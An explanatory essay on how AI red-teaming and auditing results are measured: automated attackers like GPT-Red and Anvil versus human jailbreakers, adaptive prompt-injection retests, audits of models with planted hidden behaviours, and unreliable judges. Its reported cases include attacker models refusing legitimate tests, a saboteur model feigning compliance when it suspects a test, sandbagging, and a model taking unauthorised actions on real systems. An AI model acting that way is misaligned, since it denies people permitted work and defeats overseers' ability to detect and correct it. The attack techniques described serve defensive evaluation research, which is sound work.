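Wallace and colleagues add in a footnote that GPT-Red is not always better than people, who may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that it misses. This is likely because GPT-Red always receives a goal and a place to put its text in training, so it never has to find a way into the email assistant that nobody had listed. It has also had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks. An early version did discover a class of prompt injection new to OpenAI, but outside researchers found it independently at about the same time.

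### GPT-5.6 and the meaning of a low success rate

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, then tested the result in several ways:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Attacks that people wrote for the 2025 contest | 0% |
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the contest's scenarios | Below 4% |
| Held-out sets of strong attacks and unfamiliar tasks | From 11% to nearly 50% |

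In a direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the model as its user and tries to override the developer's instructions. The 0.05% success rate is one success in 2,000 attempts.

GPT-5.6's perfect score against human attacks came after a correction, because the judge had mistakenly counted one attack as a success. People rather than GPT-Red wrote these attacks, and GPT-5.6 had not trained on them, so the result is decent evidence that the model resists more than GPT-Red's style of attack. But the attacks were several months old, and nobody had adapted them to the new model.

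The figure below 4% is an average over attempts, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier 84%, which is a share of scenarios. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance, an attacker with 25 attempts would succeed in 64% of scenarios. The true share is probably lower, since the rate was below 4% and some scenarios are harder than others. The test also left out the extra safeguards around OpenAI's products, which would stop some attacks.

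For one of the held-out sets, OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept some datasets, and all scenarios in which agents write software, out of the training entirely. GPT-5.6 did much better than earlier models, but in the worst case nearly half the attacks still succeeded.

GPT-Red's low success rate could mean that GPT-5.6 is robust or that GPT-Red is no longer strong enough to test it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so a low rate would be expected either way. The Go program KataGo similarly learned to beat each attacker it trained against, but then lost to the next one.

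GPT-Red continued to break OpenAI's older models, which rules out the possibility that it had simply stopped working. That is a positive control of a sort, but a limited one, because GPT-Red had learned its trade on those models. Four further tests would separate the explanations better:

| Test | If GPT-5.6 is robust | If GPT-Red has fallen behind |
|---|---|---|
| Train GPT-Red further, with GPT-5.6 as a defender | Success stays rare | Success recovers |
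| Bring in people or AI attackers that had no part in the training | They also do badly | Some do much better |
| Give GPT-Red a copy of GPT-5.6 with a known weakness of a new kind | It finds the weakness | It misses the weakness |
| Compare the results with attacks on the released product | Real attackers rarely succeed | Real attackers succeed more often than the tests suggest |

The further training seems the most informative, and OpenAI plans something similar, using each more robust model to train a stronger attacker. If the new attacker failed, that would be stronger evidence that the model is robust if the attacker had at least as much training as GPT-Red, because in Go an attacker trained for longer succeeded where another had stalled.

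On the published evidence, GPT-5.6 is clearly harder to attack than its predecessors. The 4% and 0.05% figures are much weaker evidence of how often a new attacker would succeed.

### Anthropic's Anvil against the bug bounty

Anthropic runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting jailbreaks. In February 2026, it set a goal of building an internal method that would match or exceed the combined abilities of all its bounty participants, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The method had to find jailbreaks that got past the classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic set a deadline of January 2027 and had "moderate confidence" of success.

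Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes a comparison, finished in October, between an automated attack system and human testers in bounties that ran from April to September 2026. Both tried to get Claude to answer the same eight questions, which three generations of classifiers were supposed to stop it from answering. In 23 of the 24 pairs of question and classifier, the automated system found a more severe jailbreak than the best human submission, and it tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties.

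Anthropic named the system Anvil in a technical post in November. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on that post, Anvil runs many independent Claude sessions in parallel, and each adjusts its attacks to the target's replies. Researchers can also suggest starting strategies.

This is a harder human baseline than OpenAI's, because Anvil had to beat the best submission for every pair. Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average when both sides had sent the same number of requests, so Anvil didn't win only by making more attempts.

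On the other hand, the human testers may not have put in much work. In one of the bounties, they spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks, which is about one and a half people working full time. They found a high-severity jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. "Weeks to months" describes how long the bounties were open, and a system that runs many sessions at once can do a lot of work in two days.

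Anthropic also chose the questions, built one of the two competitors and judged whose findings were more substantial. That judgement depends on how severe each jailbreak was, and Anthropic has pointed out that developers have no agreed way to describe severity. A result of 23 wins and no losses would probably hold under a different reasonable scale, but the margin in any one pair might change.

### Whether both sides had the same access

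智东西 compares Anvil with Anthropic's previous best automated attacker, which lacked tools for probing the classifiers' scores and exploring complex strategies. Anvil could therefore apparently probe the scores. An attacker can use a score to see how close a rejected request came to passing, whereas a person who sees only a refusal has to guess. With similar budgets, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks and the older system completed 75. Access to the scores may explain some of that improvement, but Anvil also had other new tools.

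Anthropic doesn't say in its roadmap whether the bounty participants could see the scores. Participants in an earlier bounty got feedback in response to their submissions, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). An automated attacker, by contrast, can get a response to every request and send the next one immediately.

It is therefore unclear whether Claude and the human testers had equal access, so the 23 wins can't show that Claude is better at jailbreaking than a person with the same tools. They do show that Anthropic's internal process finds worse flaws than its bounty did. That is the more important finding for a company deciding how to test its filters before a release, but not for an outsider deciding how much to fear human attackers.

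### How the rules changed the score in cybersecurity

In another comparison, Anthropic asked outside expert teams to get protected Claude models to carry out simulated cyberattacks. The experts tried 22 of the 24 combinations of task and model and reported success in 11. Anthropic read the records and found that in nine of those 11, the experts had used a second model, with weak safeguards or none, to write or run some of the code.

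Anthropic's rule required the protected model to do every step itself, which left the experts with two successes. Anvil succeeded in all 24, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours to find the first success.

The strict rule makes sense for measuring what the safeguards stop. But a criminal can also use a second model, so the looser count of 11 is closer to what skilled people could do with everything available to them. On its own, the "24 to two" comparison understates the human teams' ability.

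Attack success rate (ASR) can't rank safeguards when the attacker always succeeds, so Anthropic counted messages instead. Anvil needed 100 to 1,000 messages for most tasks without safeguards and 1,000 to 10,000 with them, an increase of up to 28-fold. The safeguards didn't stop Anvil, but a less persistent attacker might have given up.

### Speed, and the kinds of attack each side found

The headline of 智东西's report comes from a third comparison. Anvil and human experts both tried to extract Claude's full reasoning, which Anthropic hides from users. Anvil got its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while the human experts needed about 102,200, or 235 times as many.

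The ratio of 235 is very uncertain because it compares only the first success on each side, and luck strongly affects when each one comes. If both sides had a constant chance of success per request, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about six to about 9,000. Anvil was therefore almost certainly more efficient, but the ratio could easily have come out as 30 or 1,000. The most serious leaks on the two sides were about equally severe.

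Anthropic also compared the kinds of attack that people and Anvil used against the biology classifiers. Claude sorted samples of both sides' records into 54 types of strategy:

| Who used the strategy | Types |
|---|---|
| Both | 30 |
| Only people | 18 |
| Only Anvil | 6 |

So people used 48 of the 54 types, and Anvil used 36. If Anthropic had tested with Anvil alone, it would have missed more than a third of the types that people found.

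Anvil was usually better than people at carrying out a strategy, with the higher average score on 21 of the 30 types that both used. The strategies that only Anvil used had a median score of 0.65, against 0.38 for the 18 that only people used. The lower median doesn't show that Anvil missed only weak strategies. Since it usually got more out of the shared strategies than people did, some of those 18 might have scored well if Anvil had tried them.

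The overlap in this table suggests that there are about 58 types in total, including about four that neither side used. This estimate, 48 × 36 / 30, uses a formula from ecology, where researchers estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. It is probably too low, because the formula assumes that all types are equally easy to find and that the two sides searched independently, but some strategies occur to everybody, and Anvil may have started with suggestions from people. The estimate is most likely to miss types that neither a person nor Claude would readily think of.

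These figures support Wallace and colleagues' caveat. The company's attacker was faster than the human testers and made more progress with most strategies, but the humans still covered a wider range of attacks.

### A check against real attacks

Anthropic could compare its tests with what happened on its released products, which is the last of the four tests suggested above for GPT-5.6. As it improved the filters that protect Claude's hidden reasoning, it measured them in three ways. 智东西 gives these figures:

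| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that got past the filters | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed for half its sessions to succeed, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests Anvil needed for half its sessions to succeed, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Success rate of extraction attempts in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Success rate of extraction attempts in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

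All three measures improved, but by very different amounts. Anvil still got through, though it needed about three times as many requests, and real attackers still succeeded on Opus 5 a little under half as often as before. If Anthropic had looked only at the fixed attacks, it might have thought it had almost solved the problem.

The fixed attacks overstated the improvement on Opus 5 because they couldn't adapt to the new filters as real attackers could. GPT-5.6's perfect score against the 2025 human attacks may overstate its robustness for the same reason. Anvil's results were more realistic for Opus 5, but they would not have predicted the complete success on Fable 5.1. Anthropic warns that it made other improvements during the same period, so the fall in real attacks can't all be due to the work with Anvil.

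Public records of real attacks are scarce, as Kaur noted, so an outside evaluator would need a company's cooperation to make the same check.

### Why outside evaluators may have weaker attackers

Outside evaluators usually can't use the attackers described here. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that criminals can't use the skills it was trained in. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company as refusing to release it because it works so well. This precaution is sensible, but it means independent testers have to build their own attacker or use a weaker one.

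An evaluator with an ordinary Claude account could copy Anvil's design and still get almost nothing from it, because the model's normal safeguards would be on. When Anthropic left those safeguards on for the model that drives Anvil, the safeguards blocked as many as 97% of its sessions, most of them at the first request.

Computing power is another obstacle. The *GPT-5.6* system card reports that OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 per GPU-hour, the search would cost about $1 million, which a government institute might afford for one important model but a university group could not. OpenAI also used expert human testers and outside groups, so it didn't regard its automated search as sufficient.

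Government testers have had better access than most. Under agreements with Anthropic, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute examined several versions of the Constitutional Classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. With several versions, a tester can find out whether a repair removed a weakness or only blocked one example of it. The testers also built automated ways to refine their attacks. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that this work produced key findings that helped it strengthen its defences.

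In 2026 the UK institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions on real systems (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Anthropic has since developed practices for outside evaluators to follow. Access to a model with its safeguards off lets an institute measure what the model can do, or use it as an attacker, without being blocked by refusals, but it doesn't by itself provide a specially trained attacker like GPT-Red.

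Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators typically get less access than they could make use of. It has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, with deeper access to its models and internal information, and plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support this. The proposal is meant to cover who pays the evaluators and how they stay independent, since an evaluator that depends on the company for access may hesitate to publish unfavorable findings.

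Even with a weaker attacker, outsiders can find attacks that a company misses. People in the bounties used 18 types of strategy that Anvil did not, and independent researchers matched one of GPT-Red's discoveries without access to GPT-Red. But if an outside evaluator finds no successful attacks using a public model, a few hundred queries and no view of the filters' scores, that should lower estimates of the risk only slightly. To judge such a result, a reader needs to know which attacker the evaluator used, how many attempts it made and what it could see.

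## Checks on the testers: retested defences, planted flaws and faulty grading

A low attack success rate (ASR) depends on the attacker as well as the target, so one way to check a test is to repeat it with a stronger attacker. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations did this for 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*). The developers of most of these defences had reported ASRs near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

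### Twelve defences, tested twice

Many of the original tests used a fixed list of attack texts that had worked on earlier models. Others ran a general-purpose search program without adjusting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attackers, which tried an attack and revised it based on the result. For each defence, the researchers picked the method they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successful attacks by hand.

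They tested seven of the defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents. Two of these, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, change how the model receives its instructions. MELON runs the agent twice and compares its actions. The other four are filters that scan text for attacks. The table compares AgentDojo's standard fixed attack with an adaptive search that could query the target up to 800 times:

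| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
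| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, although the adaptive search found a working attack in 75% of the undefended scenarios. A developer using only the fixed attack could have added any of the seven defences to that model, measured an attack success rate of 0% and wrongly credited the defence.

An eighth defence, MetaSecAlign, is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with extra training to ignore injected instructions. Its developers had reported an ASR of 2%. In the retest, the extra training cut the fixed attack's success rate from 35% to 5%, but the adaptive attack's only from 100% to 96%. The training did make attacks harder, raising the median number of queries before a successful attack from 14 to 37.

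The adaptive attackers relied on feedback, including the filters' confidence scores, and enough attempts to use it, rather than on being more capable than their targets. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the attacks in the adaptive search, was also one of the targets. Knowing how the defence worked helped too. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with full knowledge.

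Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while the program succeeded in 69%. Only three participants tried all 29, and the best of them succeeded in 75%, while the other two did worse than the program. Most individual attempts failed. In a contest scenario that paired GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, only about one submission in 500 worked. The participants' perfect combined score therefore reflects the size and variety of the group, and the program might have done better if it had been restarted several times. By 2026, specialised attackers such as GPT-Red were beating human testers in their developers' own comparisons.

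These 12 defences are not a random sample. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that make an agent commit to a plan before it reads any outside text, because most of their attacks would certainly have failed against those defences. The retest is strong evidence that published evaluations gave false assurance about these 12, but it doesn't show that every defence will fail.

### Retests in 2026

Tests with fixed attacks still give misleading results on newer models. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports an experiment in which an attacker tried to mislead seven AI agents on 1,024 tasks. It began with an existing injection for each task and could then revise it, for up to 64 attempts in all. The last column of this table gives the highest rate that 64 independent repeats of the original injection could have produced, without any revision:

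| Target | Original injection | After up to 64 attempts | Most that repetition alone could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 31% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 79% | 32% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95% | 32% |

On the original injections, Kimi K2 looked more than three times as safe as Sonnet 5. After adapting the injections, the attacker succeeded about three times as often against Kimi K2 as against Sonnet 5. Repetition can't explain the results for the last three models, so revising the attacks must have helped. Repetition could explain the result for Sonnet 5, so the experiment doesn't show whether revision helped there.

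The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is sometimes smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best fixed attack with the best adaptive attack on each of several defences. The average attack success rate was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones on a small Qwen model, and it rose by 11.5 percentage points on a small Llama model.

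Even an adaptive test can stop too early. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust target, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries but only 66% when the attacker had the full budget. A tester who stopped at 150 queries would have reported an attack success rate of 13% instead of 34%.

Some defences have held up. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a defence that works outside the model. The average attack success rate was 25.8% without Progent, 4.2% with it under a standard attack, and 2.6% with it under an adaptive attack. The last figure is less reassuring than it looks, because an adaptive attacker can always fall back on the standard attack, so one that does worse is probably weak. The researchers wrote the adaptive attack by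 hand and ran it three times.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a longer test, with more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The one that held used ordinary code to check each reply before the user saw it, and it let through no leaks in 15,000 attacks. By the rule of three, that would put the leak rate below 0.02%, although the rule doesn't strictly apply to an adaptive attacker. A plausible reason for the result is that this kind of check doesn't have to decide whether a message is malicious, so an attacker gains nothing by persuading the model.

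Researchers have also begun to test commercial attack tools directly. *GreyZone* contains 46 attack scenarios in ten real applications, and uses its own checks to determine whether an attack worked instead of relying on the tool's report. It is connected to four testing services, but only two preliminary case studies, both of the same service, have been published so far.

### How often auditors find planted behaviour

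A retest reveals a missed flaw only if the second attacker finds it. If researchers plant flaws themselves, as DARPA did with software, they can count the misses directly. Several groups have done this with language models by training them to have a hidden bad behaviour and then having AI auditors look for it.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which Anthropic published in July 2025, describes three such auditors. One tried to identify a model's hidden objective and succeeded in 13% of attempts. It tended to get stuck on its first hypothesis. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Four copies would have been enough to reach that rate if the attempts had been independent and the right answer easy to recognise, so either the copies made the same mistakes or the combining agent often failed to pick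 out the correct finding. Another of Anthropic's agents, which holds hundreds of probing conversations, found seven of ten planted behaviours.

In an earlier game with the same hidden objective, three of four human teams found it. Human auditors did worse in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), where they couldn't identify deliberately underperforming models with only black-box access.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) compared an automated audit with and without a person. The team trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work inside Anthropic, mixed them with two harmless versions, and gave all five a lighter form of the company's usual pre-release audit. The automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, but its summary report and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. A researcher who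 spent up to two hours reading the most suspicious transcripts identified all five models correctly.

The automated auditor's notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but these warnings disappeared when it combined thousands of transcripts into one report, so a more skilled attacker wouldn't have fixed the problem. The test was also unusually difficult because even the two harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released ones. Treutlein and colleagues say that the auditor would have caught all three saboteurs if the comparison had been with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5. With only three saboteurs, the one-in-three detection rate is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

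### What AuditBench adds

A much larger set of planted behaviours gives better estimates. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on every model with each set of tools:

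| What the auditor had | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries of conversations by Petri, Anthropic's auditing toolbox | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a white-box tool meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus the best black-box tool | 58.0% |

The auditor's general capability was the same in every row, so the tools alone account for the rise in detection rate from 22% to 58%. The best tools used a second model to write many varied inputs for the target. Without that help, the auditor often left a useful tool unused, as it did in two thirds of the runs that offered one such tool.

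Extra information could also distract the auditor. In runs where it read the Petri summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as with chat alone, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. That helped with some behaviours and hurt with others. It spotted a model that defers to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but its successes with a model that withholds information to protect animals fell from 60 to 37. The white-box "honesty" tool hurt the auditor's performance because targets admitted to faults they didn't have.

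The way a model learned the behaviour affected detection about as much as the tools did. Models that learned it from written descriptions were easier to audit than models that learned it from example conversations. Stronger training against confession made detection harder still. Across all the tools, the average detection rate was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool raised the rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat.

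If we treat these rates as the sensitivity *s*, we can use the formula for a clean test to calculate how much a clean audit lowers the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour of this kind. If that chance starts at 50%, a clean audit with ordinary chat lowers it to 39%, and one with the best tool lowers it to 30%. At the 22.2% rate for the hardest models, it falls only to 44%. A tester who doesn't know how a real flaw would arise can't tell which figure applies.

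Even these figures probably overstate the auditor's ability. The auditor was told that every target had a planted behaviour, and it made ten guesses each time. It would also have made ten guesses about a harmless model, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate. But Claude Haiku 4.5 was not the most capable model available, and *AuditBench* doesn't compare auditors of different strength, so it can't show how much better a stronger one would do.

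Planting a flaw in a model can introduce another by mistake. After their first round of experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues discovered that some of their models were inventing messages from the user. The worst-affected model did this in 66.3% of test responses. The models had learned it from faulty training sets, in which an average of 11.2% of examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. Otherwise, the audits would have measured how well the auditor coped with an unintended side effect.

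### Judges that miscount

An attacker's results are only useful if the judge grades them correctly. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly and colleagues, 2024) showed that common judges greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked. They could count an attack as a success when the target agreed to a harmful request but gave a vague or useless answer. Some jailbreaks also made the target less competent, so its help was of little use. Souly and colleagues wrote a scoring guide that took the quality of the answer into account.

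That guide can overcount too. Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, gave it to three judge models and compared their majority verdicts with human labels on 1,100 replies. On average across three datasets, people agreed with only 66.5% of the judges' "successes", because the judges were flagging replies that discussed a harmful topic without giving harmful help. Agreement rose to 91.3% with a new guide based on whether the reply would enable harm, but the judges then missed 14.0% of the harmful replies, up from 9.4%. That trade-off is reasonable when ranking attacks, but less so when claiming that a model is safe.

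Other judges miss far more. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares the verdicts of several judges with human verdicts on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, though about one in six of its alarms was false. Three general chat models caught between 6% and 65%. If half of a target's replies were harmful, the measured ASR would be 49% with the classifier, 33% with the best chat model and 3% with the worst, ignoring false alarms. Adding harmless-looking text around a harmful reply also reversed the chat models' verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases.

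If a judge catches only 6% of harmful replies, even a perfect attacker will look weak. Getting more harmful replies per case could make up for this if the judge's mistakes were independent. With 20 harmful replies, the judge would catch at least one about 71% of the time. But a judge that misses one reply will often miss similar ones for the same reason.

A judge that grades ordinary replies accurately may be less accurate on the output of a new attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges when the attack, the target model and the type of request changed. According to *The Great Pretender* (2026), which studies random variation in attacks and judging, those judges did only slightly better than a coin toss on average. It is therefore often unclear whether a new attack breaks more targets or just fools the judge more often.

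An attacker that learns from a judge's scores is rewarded for fooling the judge. One of Nasr and colleagues' attackers raised its score by exploiting a known quirk of language models, so the higher score revealed nothing about the defence. This is a reason to check successes by hand, as they did, especially when the attacker was trained to get high scores.

Panfilov and colleagues paired attackers and targets of different capability, and found that a better judge was better at choosing an attacker's most effective attempt but didn't raise the ASR over 25 tries. One success among the 25 is enough, so the judge's ranking of the attempts doesn't affect that ASR. The judge matters much more when a tester keeps only the top-ranked attempt.

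### Success rates that can't be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can be compared only if the underlying quantities are comparable and each test measures its quantity accurately. Even a perfect judge can't make the comparison valid if the quantities aren't comparable.

Their experiments with Llama 2 show how the first condition can fail. They varied the settings that control the model's randomness and counted how often undisguised harmful requests worked. With one attempt per request, the ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest settings. With 49 attempts, the ASR rose as the replies became more random, because successes were spread across more requests.

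Suppose one assistant always complies with a fifth of harmful requests and never with the rest, while another has a 20% chance of complying with any harmful request on each attempt. After one attempt per request, both have an ASR of 20%. After 49 attempts, the first still has an ASR of 20%, but the second is at almost 100%. The one-attempt and 49-attempt figures are both correct, but they measure different things, and only the 49-attempt figures show that a persistent attacker would do much better against the second assistant.

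The requests may also be harmless. One large comparison of jailbreaks used 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' rules. Without any jailbreak, targets complied with 31% to 52% of them, and in some categories with more than 80%. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests on political activities and judged that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model that answers a permitted question hasn't failed, so the high ASR in that category was a poor measure of safety.

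Judges may also make more errors on one target than on another. Other researchers had noticed that their judges often marked a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each target and each attack method.

### Attackers that refuse to attack

An attacker model's own safety training can make the target look safer than it is. The security company Dreadnode built an agent that plans and runs attacks from a plain description of the goal. According to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, the agent ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours and reported an attack success rate of 85%. But it sometimes refused legitimate tests because the model behind it judged the tester's goal harmful. Highly aligned frontier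 models refused most often on sensitive subjects such as self-harm and weapons of mass destruction.

An attacker's refusals leave gaps where a missed flaw could do the most damage, and they can also distort the overall result. If an attacker refuses 40% of the cases and succeeds in 20% of the others, counting refusals as failed attacks gives an attack success rate of 12%. Testers should report refusals separately, because those cases provide no evidence about the target.

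Evaluators who need a model that is willing to attack may not be able to use the most capable one. Willingness limited Dreadnode's choice of attacker, and it used Kimi 2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which also served as the judge. Slater and colleagues had to drop GPT-5.6 Sol from part of their study because it refused so often.

### Attackers and judges that share the target's blind spots

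When one model both attacks and judges, it may overlook the same thing in both roles. Goel and colleagues studied this problem across different models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), measuring how much more often language models make the same mistakes than their accuracy alone would suggest. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and judge models gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

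These results come from ordinary benchmark questions, so they don't show directly that similar models miss the same security flaws. If similar models do, adding more testers will help less than it seems. Two auditors that each miss 30% of flaws would together miss 9% if their mistakes were independent, but still 30% if their mistakes were identical. Similarly, a majority vote of three independent judges that are each right 80% of the time is right about 90% of the time, while three copies of one judge are no more accurate than that judge alone. Gautam and colleagues took their three judges from different companies for this reason.

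An attacker model can find flaws in a copy of itself. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, the strongest attacker was Gemini 4 Argon, and it succeeded in 34% of its attacks on Gemini 4 Argon. The experiment can't show how many flaws it missed, and a less capable attacker from another model family might find some of them. A tester with a limited budget may therefore do better to add a different model than to run the strongest one for longer.

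### Targets that recognise a test

All of these checks assume that the target behaves in the test as it would in real use. A model that recognises the test may behave better. Suppose an auditor would draw out a hidden behaviour in half of its scenes, but the target recognises 80% of the scenes as tests and behaves well in them. If recognition is equally likely in every scene, the auditor will see the behaviour in only 10% of them. Staging more scenes can make up for this, unless the target recognises every one.

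Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave early evidence that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In about 13% of an automated auditor's transcripts, the model remarked that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed some of the internal activity linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. Counting remarks probably understates how often models recognise tests, because they can do so without mentioning it.

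In Treutlein and colleagues' audit, for example, one saboteur was ordered to release another AI model without permission. It reasoned that the scene might be a test and that refusing could earn it more freedom for real sabotage later. It then refused, which was the correct action. The auditor could see the problem only because the saboteur had written out its reasoning.

That saboteur was not trained to hide its aims. Treutlein and colleagues therefore present their result as evidence about overt saboteurs, and leave the harder case of models that can recognise an audit to future work. The detection rate for overt saboteurs could be far higher than the rate for a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test.

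One remedy is to make tests more realistic. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced the "realism win rate", which measures how easily an audit transcript can be told apart from a real one. Researchers there used it to study whether an auditor builds more convincing coding scenarios when given material from real use. Developers can also look for failures in real traffic, where there is no staged scenario for the model to recognise, but by then the model is already in use.
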